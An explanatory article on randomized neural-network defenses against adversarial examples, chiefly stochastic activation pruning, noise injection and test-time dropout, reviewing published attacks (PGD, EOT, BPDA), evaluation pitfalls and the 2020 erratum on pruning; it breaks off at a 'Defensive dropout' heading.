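# Random activations and weight noise as defenses against adversarial examples

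## How random noise inside a network affects an attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated bound, so that a classifier gets it wrong. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the change to an image that most increased a network's prediction error, and found that a hardly perceptible change was enough to make the network misclassify the image. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different images. Attackers exploit this in transfer attacks by computing adversarial examples on one model and trying them on another.

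Some defenses make the network itself random. Each time it runs, the network drops some activations, adds Gaussian noise to its layers, or samples new weights, so the function an attacker faces changes slightly from run to run. Whether this protects the network depends on how the noise affects the attacker's calculation.

### The attacker, the attack and adversarial training

The perturbation bound ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. A common choice is ε = 8/255, about 0.031, on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small color photographs in ten classes.

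A small change to each pixel can do damage because an image has so many pixels. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) considered a unit that computes a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of average size m. An attacker who shifts every pixel by ε, each in the direction of its weight's sign, moves the sum by εmn, so the total effect grows with n while the change per pixel stays fixed. This reasoning led them to the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the network's loss. The loss is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability.

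Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of the same kind. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, each step is

x′ ← Π[ x′ + α · sign(∇L(f(x′), y)) ]

Here f is the network, y is the correct label, and L is the loss. The gradient ∇ is taken with respect to the pixels of the altered image x′, α is the step size, and Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value.

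The attacker needs the network to compute that gradient. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) set out the usual assumption for randomized defenses, which is that a white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights, the defense and the distribution of its noise, but not the draws the defender will use at test time. This attacker can run a private copy of the network as often as they like, with their own noise draws.

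The best-established defense needs no randomness at test time. Adversarial training generates adversarial examples against the network as it learns and trains on those. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem: choose the weights θ that minimize the average, over training images, of the largest loss any allowed change δ can cause,

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

They used PGD to approximate the inner maximum. On CIFAR-10, their network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images (its clean accuracy), compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Under 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255, it correctly classified 45.8% (its robust accuracy). Any measured robust accuracy is an upper limit, since a better attack may find adversarial examples that the one used missed.

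Adversarial training remains the standard defense against which others are compared. *VanillaBench* (2026) takes its adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, including 98 for CIFAR-10 at this bound. RobustBench scores each model with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that needs no tuning.

### Where the noise enters

A stochastic network has a second argument. Its output is f(x; z), where the noise draw z stands for all the random numbers that the network uses in one run. Consider a single layer that turns incoming activations h into φ(Wh), where W is a matrix of weights and φ a simple nonlinear function. Noise can enter at three places:

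- In the activations: φ(W(z ⊙ h)). The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and each entry of z is either zero, which drops that activation, or a factor that scales up the survivors to compensate.
- In the layer's input: φ(W(h + σz)), where z is Gaussian and σ sets the strength of the noise.
- In the weights: φ((W + σz)h), where z is now a whole matrix of random numbers.

Gaussian noise on a layer's input has the same size for every image, so a network can learn to reduce its relative effect by making the activations larger. Goodfellow and colleagues saw networks do this when they applied adversarial perturbations to hidden layers. Larger activations don't help when activations are randomly dropped, because the disturbance grows with them. Weight noise adds σzh to the layer's sum, so it also grows with the activation h, but larger weights can still make it relatively small.

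The notation also covers random transformations of the image, where z determines the transformation. Much of the evidence about attacking randomized defenses comes from defenses that transform the image, and the mathematics of the attack is the same for noise inside the network.

### Why defenders expected noise to help

Most directly, defenders hoped that noise would make the gradient less useful to an attacker. PGD follows the gradient from a run of the network, and in a stochastic network that gradient depends on the noise drawn for that run. The next run draws new noise, so the step may be useless against it.

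Defenders also hoped to gain robustness by running the network n times and choosing the class with the highest mean probability, called the averaged prediction. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) lists the explanations proposed at the time for why randomness might help: it smooths away the winding parts of the decision boundary where adversarial examples often lie, it works as an ensemble, or it presents the attacker with a moving target.

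Training with noise might also help by itself. For small Gaussian noise on a layer's input, a second-order expansion of the loss gives

E[L(h + σz)] ≈ L(h) + ½σ² · tr(H)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to h, and tr(H) is the sum of its diagonal entries. A network that minimizes the left-hand side therefore pays a penalty for sharp upward curvature around its training points, which favors a smoother function.

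There was early reason to doubt this defense, because random noise rarely points in the worst direction. In the weighted sum above, an attacker's change contributes εmn, whereas random changes of ±ε mostly cancel and typically contribute about εm√n. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, the attacker's change therefore has about 55 times the effect of random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues tested training with random pixel noise on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. It left error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% on fast-gradient examples, depending on the type of noise, while adversarial training reduced the rate from 89.4% to 17.9%. Because the noise was added to pixels rather than hidden layers, these results are some evidence against internal noise but don't rule it out.

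Gao, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* that training a network on noisy inputs, which defenders do to keep clean accuracy up, makes the network insensitive to the noise, so the noise no longer hinders the attacker. In their toy case, the input is one number with mean +1 or −1 depending on its class, and the undefended classifier uses only its sign. The defense adds random noise with mean 1. Retraining moves the threshold to cancel that mean, and a majority vote over many draws removes the remaining variation, which restores the undefended classifier. Their argument concerns noise applied before the network, but noise inside it involves the same tension between keeping accuracy and disrupting the attack.

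### Expectation over transformation

An attacker who cannot predict z can still aim at the average over z, that is, look for an x′ that maximizes E[L(f(x′; z), y)]. An expectation is a weighted sum over possible draws, with the probabilities p(z) as weights. If those probabilities do not depend on the image, and the loss is reasonably smooth, the gradient passes through the sum:

∇E[L(f(x′; z), y)] = ∇∫ p(z) L(f(x′; z), y) dz = ∫ p(z) ∇L(f(x′; z), y) dz = E[∇L(f(x′; z), y)]

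So the gradient of the expectation is the expectation of the gradient, and the attacker can estimate it by sampling. They run the network k times on the same image with fresh draws, compute a gradient each time, and average:

ĝ = (1/k) · Σ ∇L(f(x′; zᵢ), y)

The estimate is right on average for any k, and its standard deviation shrinks as 1/√k. Gaussian noise and ordinary dropout satisfy the condition on p(z). If the chance of dropping an activation depends on the activation itself, the formula omits a term and is only approximate, though often good enough.

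Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) developed expectation over transformation (EOT) in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* to make physical objects that a classifier would misread from any angle. At each gradient step, they sampled new poses, lighting and camera noise, and optimized the object's surface pattern for the average over these samples. The classifier labeled their 3D-printed turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in two. The derivation also applies when the randomness is inside the network, and a year later Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the method against randomized defenses.

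A defense by Xie and colleagues randomly resized and padded each image. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) reduced its accuracy to zero, compared with 32.8% under the designers' own strongest attack. The designers had considered an attack over a larger set of random patterns computationally impossible, but EOT needs only a sample of the patterns.

### One draw per step, or many

Published evaluations of stochastic networks have used two versions of PGD, which Zimmermann (2019) compares in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, an analysis of a defense with random weights. Naive PGD draws new noise once at each step and follows the resulting gradient. Averaged PGD follows the mean gradient over k draws, which takes k times as much computation per step. Zimmermann was concerned that the gradient from a single draw can point in an unrepresentative direction.

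The gradient from a single draw is less representative when its noise is large relative to its mean. Suppose that for one pixel the gradient follows a Gaussian distribution across draws, with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.5. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. One draw gives the right sign with probability Φ(0.1/0.5), or about 58%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging ten draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.16 and raises the probability to 74%, and averaging a hundred raises it to 98%.

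On these figures, single-draw PGD can still be effective because the noise averages out over many steps. Suppose it takes 100 steps, each with a fresh draw, and the mean gradient stays constant. About 58 steps move a pixel in the right direction and 42 in the wrong one, a net gain of 16 steps with a standard deviation of about 10. The pixel ends up on the right side of its starting value more than nine times in ten. This requires 100 gradients, as many as one step with k = 100, but the averaging happens in the image instead of in the gradient.

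Clipping partly undoes this. With ε = 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a pixel has room for only four net steps in either direction, and wrong steps keep moving it back from the edge. If each step has a 58% chance of being in the right direction, the pixel settles, on average, a little under halfway to the bound. With steps a quarter of that size, it settles about five-sixths of the way there, but takes on the order of a hundred steps to do so.

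This fits what Gao and colleagues found when they retested defenses that others had broken with EOT. Attacks without EOT worked well when they ran for more iterations with smaller steps, and EOT helped only where the defense was random enough. In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023), a randomized defense was likewise no weaker against EOT than against standard PGD. A low k therefore doesn't prove that an evaluation is bad. The evaluator has to raise k, and separately the number of steps, until accuracy stops falling.

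A high k doesn't prove that an attack is good, either. Sitawarin and colleagues tuned a defense built from random image transformations and attacked it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at ε = 16/255. A baseline EOT attack lowered accuracy only from 89.0% to 70.8%, while an attack with a different loss function and a better optimizer lowered it to 6.3%. They attribute the gap largely to the variance of the gradients, and averaging is only one way to reduce that variance.

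*DRIFT* (2025) attributes the weakness of most stochastic defenses to gradients that still share a consistent direction across random draws. In the example above, that direction is the mean of 0.1. With more noise, finding it takes more computation, but it is still there. DRIFT proposes training a set of filters so that their gradients point in different directions.

### Substitute gradients and gradient masking

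Averaging works only if each run yields a usable gradient. Some defenses include operations, such as rounding, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere or does not exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to attack these defenses. The attacker runs the defended network forward unchanged, but replaces the operation with a similar, differentiable one on the backward pass. If a preprocessing step g returns nearly the image it received, the replacement can be the identity function. The attacker then computes g(x) and takes the gradient of the rest of the network at g(x). The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps. Attackers combine BPDA with EOT against defenses that are both random and non-differentiable.

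An attack is weaker when it approximates a defense's transformations poorly. Sitawarin and colleagues re-created BaRT, a defense that applies many random image transformations, and attacked it with small networks trained to imitate each one. The model's accuracy under this attack was 52.3%. It fell to 36.5% when they used the identity function instead of the trained networks, and to 25.2% when they used exact gradients wherever these existed.

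Both techniques respond to gradient masking: apparent robustness that arises because gradients are uninformative, though adversarial examples still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses from a single 2018 conference and found that seven relied on it, among them one that randomly dropped activations. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They also listed five warning signs:

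- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones, which suggests that the iterative attack is getting stuck.
- Black-box attacks, which use no gradients from the defended model, succeed more often than white-box attacks.
- Attacks with no bound on the change fail to reach 100% success, although an attacker who may alter an image at will can simply replace it.
- Random sampling within the bound finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
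- A larger bound does not bring more success.

The list describes symptoms and may not catch every case. Noise weakens one of its tests in particular. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide for people who test defenses, notes that randomized models were then the most common kind to defeat gradient-free attacks too, so a failed black-box attack on a stochastic network offers little reassurance. The guide recommends fixing the noise at a single draw. If the attack still fails, the attack is probably at fault. Once it works, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness and measure how the success rate falls.

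In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) attacked a defense that classifies noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers. The defense's loss around an image was so spiky that plain gradient descent was unlikely to work. Fixing the noise made the loss much smoother, and averaging over many runs made it somewhat smoother. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the defense kept 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but about 11% under their adapted attacks, measured on 100 images. Noise accounted for only part of this difference. The largest single drop, from 54.0% to 32.6%, came from computing the attack on a version with a simpler rule for combining the layers. Averaging gradients over random draws (EOT) lowered accuracy by another five points. Using more draws helped up to about 100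 per step, but not consistently beyond that.

### What counts as a successful attack

A stochastic network may classify the same altered image correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, so its score depends on how the runs are counted. For example, a network might classify an altered image correctly in 30% of runs and assign it to one particular wrong class in the rest. This image adds 0.3 to the expected number of correct answers if it is scored on a single run, but it will normally count as wrong if the prediction is averaged over many runs. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also reported a rule that favors the defender, under which an attack succeeds only if the network errs in all 10 runs. By that rule, the attack on this image fails 97% of the time, since 0.7¹⁰ is about 0.03.

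An attack on a random network can be scored against the network's averaged prediction or against individual draws, and there is a case for each. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that the averaged prediction is the real classifier, so the attacker must beat that. In its experiments, many images changed label between runs when the average covered about 10 draws but were consistently correct at about 150, so scoring on too few draws would have counted chance errors as successful attacks. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider an attacker who can resubmit the same image and needs to succeed only once. If the network is right with probability p on each try, it is right on all N tries with probability p^N, which shrinks toward zero as N grows unless p is exactly 1. A network that keeps one fixed draw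 gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the image doesn't help. Counting a single success as a win seems more realistic for a spam filter or a malware scanner, and under that rule the randomness helps the attacker.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) restricted its leaderboard to networks with a fully deterministic forward pass, partly because noisy gradients make standard attacks much less effective and partly because robust accuracy must be defined differently when the decision varies between runs. Published figures for stochastic networks therefore come mostly from their designers or from researchers trying to break them, and two figures are comparable only if they use the same perturbation bound, attack, number of noise draws and counting rule.

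## Stochastic activation pruning and the attacks on it

Stochastic activation pruning sets randomly chosen activations to zero each time a network runs and scales up the rest. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* as a defense that could be added to an already trained network. In the same year, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reported that expectation over transformation (EOT) reduced the defended network's accuracy to zero. Two years later, one of the designers and one of the attackers found that this attack had targeted a faulty implementation of the defense. They then broke the correct version with a different attack.

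### How the pruning works

The algorithm treats the layers in order. For a layer with activations h₁, h₂, and so on, it takes four steps:

1. Give each activation a probability proportional to its magnitude, pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σ|hₖ|.
2. Pick an activation at random with these probabilities, r times in all. The same activation can come up more than once.
3. Set every activation that never came up to zero.
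4. Divide each of the others by qⱼ = 1 − (1 − pⱼ)^r.

The next layer takes the result as input and repeats the same steps, so one noise draw z consists of all the picks in all the layers. A single pick misses activation j with probability 1 − pⱼ, and all r picks miss it with probability (1 − pⱼ)^r, so the activation survives with probability qⱼ = 1 − (1 − pⱼ)^r.

Take a layer with activations 4, 3, 2 and 1, and let r = 4. The magnitudes add up to 10, which gives these values:

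| Activation | p | q | Value if it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.87 | 4.60 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.76 | 3.95 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.59 | 3.39 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 2.91 |

If the four picks are the first activation, the third, the first again and the second, the layer passes on (4.60, 3.95, 3.39, 0). If the next run picks only the first and second, it passes on (4.60, 3.95, 0, 0). On average, about 2.6 of the four activations survive.

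Dividing by q keeps each activation correct on average, since the result is h/q with probability q and zero otherwise, but the value in any single run can be far off. The smallest activation in the example, which is 1, becomes either 2.91 or 0. For very small activations, q is close to rp, so any that survive take a value near Σ|hₖ|/r regardless of their original size. An activation of 0.01 in this layer would survive about once in 250 runs and then enter the next layer as 2.5.

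Dhillon and colleagues set r as a percentage of the number of activations in the layer. Even at 100%, the setting they preferred, the method prunes many activations because some are picked more than once. In a large layer of equal activations, each would survive with probability 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Activations that are already zero are never picked, which leaves more picks for the rest. Increasing r brings the network closer to the original and makes it less random, while decreasing r lowers clean accuracy.

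The method needs no retraining because it roughly preserves the network's output. In a purely linear network, the output averaged over noise draws would equal the original output. Nonlinear layers break that equality, but the designers found that the pruned network still behaved much like the original. The method also tends to keep large activations, whereas ordinary dropout removes large and small ones equally often and so does more damage to a network that was not trained with it.

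### The argument from game theory

The designers described attack and defense as a zero-sum game. The defender chooses a probability distribution π over versions of the network, and the attacker chooses a distribution ρ over allowed changes δ. The defender wants

min over π of max over ρ of E[ L(f(x + δ; z), y) ]

with z drawn from π and δ from ρ. In games of this kind, the best strategy for each side is generally a random one, which game theorists call a mixed strategy.

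Suppose a defender has two networks, and an attacker can change an image to fool either one, but not both at once. If the defender always uses the same network, the attacker succeeds every time, but if the defender picks one by coin toss, the attacker succeeds half the time.

The argument supports randomizing over networks that fail in different ways. It doesn't justify pruning by magnitude in particular, which is a fixed rule rather than the solution to the minimization over π. If one change fools both networks, the coin toss doesn't help. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, raise this problem for noise-based defenses in general. Every noisy version derives from one underlying network, so an attacker can target that network and expect the result to fool most versions. Their defense instead switches at random between separately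 trained blocks of weights.

### The original tests

Dhillon and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier that reached 89.8% accuracy on clean images without the defense. They pruned after every nonlinear layer and used averaged predictions. They measured attack size in pixel levels out of 255, so their four-level attacks correspond to ε ≈ 0.016, half the common bound of 8/255.

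Dhillon and colleagues mainly used the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, with the gradient averaged over 100 noise draws. They reported that pruning raised accuracy over the undefended network by 12.2, 16.3 and 12.8 percentage points at changes of one, two and four levels. It lowered accuracy by 6.5 points when there was no attack and by 5.2 points at 16 levels.

They also ran an iterative attack, which moved each pixel by one level per step. In one version they computed it on the pruned network, averaging ten noise draws at each step. In the other they computed it on the undefended network and tried the resulting images on the pruned one. Accuracy was as follows:

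| Change in pixel levels | Undefended network | Pruned network, attack computed on it | Pruned network, attack computed on the undefended one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 66.3% | 82.0% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 50.1% | 80.2% | 67.0% |
| 4 | 31.0% | 76.7% | 50.8% |

At four levels, the pruned network's robust accuracy is at most 50.8%, because a white-box attacker has the weights and can turn off the pruning, compute adversarial examples on the plain network, and submit those to the pruned one. Adversarial examples computed on the pruned network itself are less effective and leave its accuracy at 76.7%, compared with 31.0% for the undefended network under attack.

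The gap is also a symptom of gradient masking. An attack that uses the defended network's own gradients should do at least as well as one that uses the gradients of a different function. Here it did 26 points worse, so those gradients must have been misleading. The designers attributed the gap to iterative attacks on the pruned network being noisier and needing more computation. That is a fair description of gradient masking, but they did not conclude that their higher figures overstated the defense.

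Another symptom is that their one-step attack beat their iterative one. With a perturbation of two levels, the pruned network kept about 72.7% accuracy under the one-step attack and 80.2% under the iterative one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list this pattern as a warning sign. Part of the difference comes from the number of noise draws, which was 100 for the one-step attack and ten per step for the iterative one. With a perturbation of one level, both attacks take the same single step, and accuracy was about 78.5% with 100 draws and 82.0% with ten.

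The iterative attack also stopped after only four steps of one level each, just enough to reach the bound of four levels. A pixel reaches that bound only if all four steps go the same way. If each averaged gradient has the right sign 74% of the time, as in the earlier example with ten draws, the pixel moves on average just under two levels in the right direction. An attack with a few hundred smaller steps would have had time to correct steps in the wrong direction.

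Dhillon and colleagues did account for randomness in their evaluation. They derived from the game-theoretic formula that an attacker should follow the sign of the expected gradient and estimate it by sampling, which is the same method as EOT. Their one-step attacks used up to 1,000 draws. Accuracy kept falling as the number of draws rose, although the pruned network still did better than the undefended one at perturbations of one and two levels. They reported that attacking 512 images on eight GPUs took about six hours with 1,000 draws and about 20 seconds with one.

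So they tested many draws with one step and few draws with four steps, but never many draws with many steps. The computation required explains this choice but does not make the defense stronger. Athalye and colleagues note in their general advice that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defense more robust.

The designers also applied pruning to agents that play six Atari games. Without an attack, pruning lowered the agents' rewards in every game, by between 4.5% and 65.8%. Under attack it usually raised them, in one case by 3,426%. The gains under attack are relative to the attacked agent without pruning, so a very large percentage can reflect that agent's low score. The same doubt about the attack's gradients applies here.

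### Gaussian noise on the same network

Dhillon and colleagues also tried simpler ways to randomize the trained ResNet-20. They added Gaussian noise with mean 0 to each weight, or multiplied each weight by Gaussian noise with mean 1, and then did the same to the activations. They varied the strength of the noise and attacked each version with gradients averaged over noise draws.

None of the four types of noise gave the network any robustness. The network with noisy weights behaved much like the undefended one, but stronger additive noise lowered its accuracy under attack. Adding noise to the activations did worse, and accuracy dropped quickly as either the noise or the attacker's change to the input grew. Multiplying the activations by noise made little difference.

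Pruning all but the largest weights, with no randomness, did not make the network less vulnerable until so few weights remained that accuracy on clean inputs collapsed. Sampling the weights by magnitude, with the same rule that worked for activations, improved robustness at most marginally, and only against small adversarial changes to the input.

The designers called it an open question why pruning activations worked when the other methods did not. Pruning activations probably looked more robust because it disrupted the attacker's gradients more. If a layer adds noise η to an activation h, the derivative of h + η with respect to h is 1 on every run, so the noise affects the gradient only through later nonlinear layers. Pruning an activation multiplies the gradient there by either 0 or 1/q, where q is the probability of keeping the activation. Pruning weights does the same at each weight,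 but each activation feeds many weights, so the independent errors partly cancel in the sum.

These baselines show the effect of test-time noise alone, because the network was trained without the noise. Their negative results are fairly trustworthy despite the weak attack, because a stronger attack could only have lowered the accuracy further.

### The attack of 2018

Athalye and colleagues wrote their own version of the defense and applied it to a wide ResNet, a larger classifier with 95% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. They described the original evaluation as a single step along the gradient, and objected that the gradient for one noise draw poorly represents a random network. However, the published defense paper averaged gradients and included an iterative attack. The main difference in their own attack was that it ran gradient descent until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000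 steps across their study. At each step they summed the gradients from k = 10 noise draws.

The attackers first had to deal with enormous gradients, because small activations have a keep probability q close to zero and the backward pass divides by q.

With the problem solved, accuracy fell to 9% at ε = 0.015 and to 0% at ε = 0.031. The smaller bound is close to the perturbation of four pixel levels at which the designers had reported 76.7%. Changing the amount of pruning made little difference. Accuracy at ε = 0.031 was below 10% even when an attack counted as successful only if the model erred in all ten runs.

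### An independent test

Wang and colleagues tested pruning a year later as one of several baselines for their own defense. They used a small CIFAR-10 network with 79.17% clean accuracy and pruned only between two fully connected layers. The pruned network resisted 29.40% of PGD attacks on average across several attack strengths, compared with 29.18% for the undefended network. At ε = 8/255 every attack succeeded, including targeted attacks, where the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance.

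This was a much milder version of the defense. It lowered clean accuracy by 0.01 points, compared with 6.5 for the original, and the gradient hardly varied between runs. The result is therefore little evidence about a network with pruning at every layer.

Their comparison of attacks is more useful. Averaging over ten noise draws made the attacks only marginally stronger, and averaging over more brought no significant further gain. They also tried a "fixed-randomness" attack, which computes adversarial examples on the network without its noise and then tests them on the defended network. It worked about as well as averaging against pruning, dropout and Gaussian noise, and needed a tenth of the gradient computations. Dhillon and colleagues had found the same weakness in their own test, where the attack computed on the undefended network was the stronger one.

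### The erratum and the second attack

In *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, Dhillon and Carlini (2020) reported that the 2018 attack targeted a weakened version of the defense. The reimplementation of the defense classified each image from a single run instead of averaging predictions, as the original did, and set r to twice the correct value.

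Averaging predictions over many runs helps the defender when the network's errors are spread across several wrong labels. Suppose an altered image gets the right label in 40% of runs and each of three wrong labels in 20%. A single run is correct 40% of the time. If the network is about equally confident in every run, the averaged prediction is almost always correct, because the right label has the highest average probability.

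Doubling r makes the network less random. In the example layer, increasing r from 4 to 8 raises the activations' chances of survival from 0.87, 0.76, 0.59 and 0.34 to 0.98, 0.94, 0.83 and 0.57. In a large layer of equal activations, doubling r means pruning removes 14% of them instead of 37%.

The ten-out-of-ten result suggests that the second fault mattered more. For over 90% of the images, the copied defense gave a wrong answer in all ten runs, and averaging those runs would rarely have recovered the right one. The two versions also differed in that the original draws r times from all the activations in a layer (multinomial sampling), while the copy decides separately whether to keep each activation (binomial sampling). For the same q, this difference should matter little in a layer with thousands of activations.

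The EOT attack had completely broken the defense in 2018, but it no longer did so once Dhillon and Carlini had corrected the defense. The attack's targeted success rate stayed below 50% even after 10,000 iterations. The network may still have been less than 50% accurate, since an attack that misses its target class can cause some other error.

A transfer attack that ignored the defense reached 70% targeted success, beating the white-box attack, which used the exact gradients of the defended network. This was the same warning sign as in the original paper.

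Dhillon and Carlini's successful attack used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They ran the network forward with pruning, then computed the gradient as if there were no pruning. This reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

BPDA was an unusual choice here because pruning, unlike rounding, has a usable derivative once the random choice of which activations to keep is fixed. Athalye and colleagues had mentioned in a footnote that BPDA could supply a more useful gradient even for a differentiable network. Dhillon and Carlini caution that BPDA often makes an attack less effective. If the true gradient is good, replacing it discards information.

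### Why averaging failed

Two properties of the algorithm can explain why averaging was not enough. First, the noise in the gradient multiplies from layer to layer. The gradient at a pixel is a sum over paths through the network, and every pruned layer multiplies each path by 0 or by 1/q.

A path through 20 layers, with q = 0.63 at each, survives in about one run in 10,000, and in that run the pruning multiplies its contribution by about 10,000. The mean is correct, but an attacker who averages ten runs will almost never see the path. With r doubled, q is about 0.86 and the path survives in about one run in 18. This may be why ten runs were enough against the faulty copy.

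The calculation overstates the problem for the whole network, because a real gradient sums over a vast number of paths whose errors partly cancel, and a ResNet has connections that skip layers. But it still shows why a change in r that looks modest in one layer can determine whether an attack works on a deep network.

The other property is a bias that no amount of averaging removes. Because p and q come from the activations, the probabilities of the noise depend on the image, so EOT is only approximate here. The full gradient has two terms:

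∇E[L] = Σ p(z | x′) ∇L(f(x′; z), y) + Σ L(f(x′; z), y) ∇p(z | x′)

The sums run over all possible noise draws. EOT estimates the first term and leaves out the second, which describes how changing the image changes the probability of each draw.

The example layer shows how large the omission can be. Pruning and rescaling preserve each activation's average, so if the activation 4 rises slightly, its average output rises by the same amount and the true derivative is 1. An attacker who differentiates h/q on the runs where the activation survives, including the dependence of q on h, gets an average of 0.76 for the activation 4 and 0.24 for the activation 1. More draws bring the estimate closer to these figures rather than to 1.

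The noise-free backward pass sets the derivative of every pruning step to 1 on every run. For a single layer, this is exactly the derivative of the average output, with no noise from the random picks. The full gradient is still an approximation because the later layers are nonlinear, but its direction changes little from run to run.

The transfer attack and BPDA both use gradients computed without pruning, so the forward pass must explain why the first succeeds 70% of the time and the second breaks the defense almost completely. The transfer attack runs entirely on the unpruned network and can stop making progress once that network is fooled. BPDA takes the loss and activations from the pruned network, so each step responds to the current pruning. Athalye and colleagues had seen the same pattern with two other defenses. When they used the substitute in both passes instead of only the backward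 pass, the attack became many times less effective against one defense and failed completely against the other.

### Copying a defense

Athalye and colleagues correctly concluded that stochastic activation pruning can be broken, but they tested an incorrect implementation of it. A correct implementation is just as vulnerable, though their attack, EOT, did not break it. Someone who had implemented the defense correctly and attacked it only with EOT might have concluded that it was fairly robust, even after running more iterations.

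One safeguard is to reproduce the designers' figures with their own attack before trying a new one. Athalye and colleagues did this for two other defenses in the same study, but they don't mention doing so for pruning. Comparing clean accuracy might also have helped, because a network with r doubled should lose less of it than the original did.

Dhillon and Carlini also draw lessons about releasing code. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues counted four of the defenses they studied as having complete source code available. Pruning was not among them, although its designers had published sample code. The attackers released all their reimplementations, so others could compare their version of pruning with the original.

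Pruning still looks good under weak attacks. *PAT* (2024), a study of classifiers for brain signals recorded by EEG, tests it as one of eight existing defenses, alongside adversarial training. Averaged over three datasets of imagined movements, pruning raised accuracy under ordinary PGD from 24.0% to 41.8% and lowered accuracy without an attack from 55.7% to 50.0%. On one dataset it had the highest accuracy under attack of any method in its group, ahead of adversarial training. *PAT* describes no averaging over noise draws and no noise-free backward pass, so its figures for pruning may reflect gradient masking more than robustness.

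### Pruning an adversarially trained network

Dhillon and colleagues also claimed that pruning adds to the benefit of adversarial training. They trained a ResNet-20 on a mixture of 80% ordinary images and 20% adversarial examples with changes of two levels. It scored 75.0% on clean images, and 72.9%, 70.9% and 67.5% against changes of one, two and four levels. Adding pruning lowered clean accuracy to 74.1% and made little difference against small changes, but it raised accuracy by 7.8 points at 16 levels and 7.9 points at 32.

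The designers measured those gains with one-step attacks, using changes eight and sixteen times as large as those the network had trained on. Pruning added almost nothing within the range that adversarial training was meant to cover. On the ordinarily trained network, pruning had instead helped against small changes and hurt against changes of 16 levels. The designers don't explain the difference.

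No published work seems to have used an attack known to work on pruning to re-test its combination with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues reported results for pruning alone. In their summary, they marked the defenses whose designers proposed combining them with adversarial training, and they did not mark pruning. Wang and colleagues tested pruning and adversarial training separately.

Two other defenses in the 2018 study give a rough idea of whether combining a defense with adversarial training helps. PixelDefend uses a generative model to clean up an image before classifying it. Combined with adversarial training, it was no more robust than adversarial training alone. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a string of zeros and ones. Its designers reported 80% accuracy at ε = 0.031 when they combined it with a form of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues reduced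 this to 30%, which is lower than an adversarially trained network achieves without the encoding. They attributed the shortfall to training against an attack that was too weak.

Pruning differs in that its designers applied it after adversarial training had finished. The underlying network keeps whatever robustness it learned, so the combination might not be much less robust than adversarial training alone. The noise-free backward pass could be used to test whether the combination is more robust, and this would take little computation because each step needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network.

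## Dropout kept on at test time

Dropout is a training method that switches off randomly chosen units of a network. At each training step, every unit in a chosen layer has the same probability r, the dropout rate, of outputting zero. The network divides the outputs of the remaining units by 1 − r so that each unit's average output is the same as it would be without dropout. A layer of n units has 2ⁿ possible masks, or patterns of dropped units, so training with dropout amounts to training many sub-networks that share weights. Because any unit may be dropped, units learn to depend less on one another, which reduces overfitting.

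Dropout normally stops when training ends, and the full network makes the predictions. Leaving it on produces a stochastic network in which the noise draw z is the dropout mask. The defender can run this network once per image or use Monte Carlo dropout, which averages the predictions from several runs.

Dropout drops large and small activations with equal probability, so it disturbs a layer more than stochastic activation pruning does. In the earlier example layer, with activations 4, 3, 2 and 1, suppose dropout keeps the same number of activations on average as pruning. It then turns the 4 into either 6.2 or 0, and the layer's total has a standard deviation of about 4.1, compared with at most 3.1 under pruning. Dropout is also easier to attack by averaging, because the gradient estimate from expectation over transformation (EOT) is right on average for dropout but not for pruning.

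### Defensive dropout

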